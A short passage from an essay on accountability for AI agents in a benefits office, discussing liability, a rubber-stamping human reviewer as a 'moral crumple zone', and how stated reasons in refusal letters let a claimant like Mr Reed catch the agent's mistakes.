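Liability determines who pays when an agent causes harm. If the office or its supplier had to compensate people like Mr Reed, they would have a reason to test what the agent does when a clinic doesn't reply, even if Ana approved everything without looking. Liability could also fall on Ana, and signing 300 reasons a day would make her easier to blame. Passi and Singh use Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for somebody in that position, who absorbs the blame for a failure that others shaped.

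Liability would compensate Mr Reed only if he discovered the mistake, and he would have no income while he waited for the money. If the refusal letter said "the county hospital has no record of treatment between February and August", he could reply within days that he had never been treated there.
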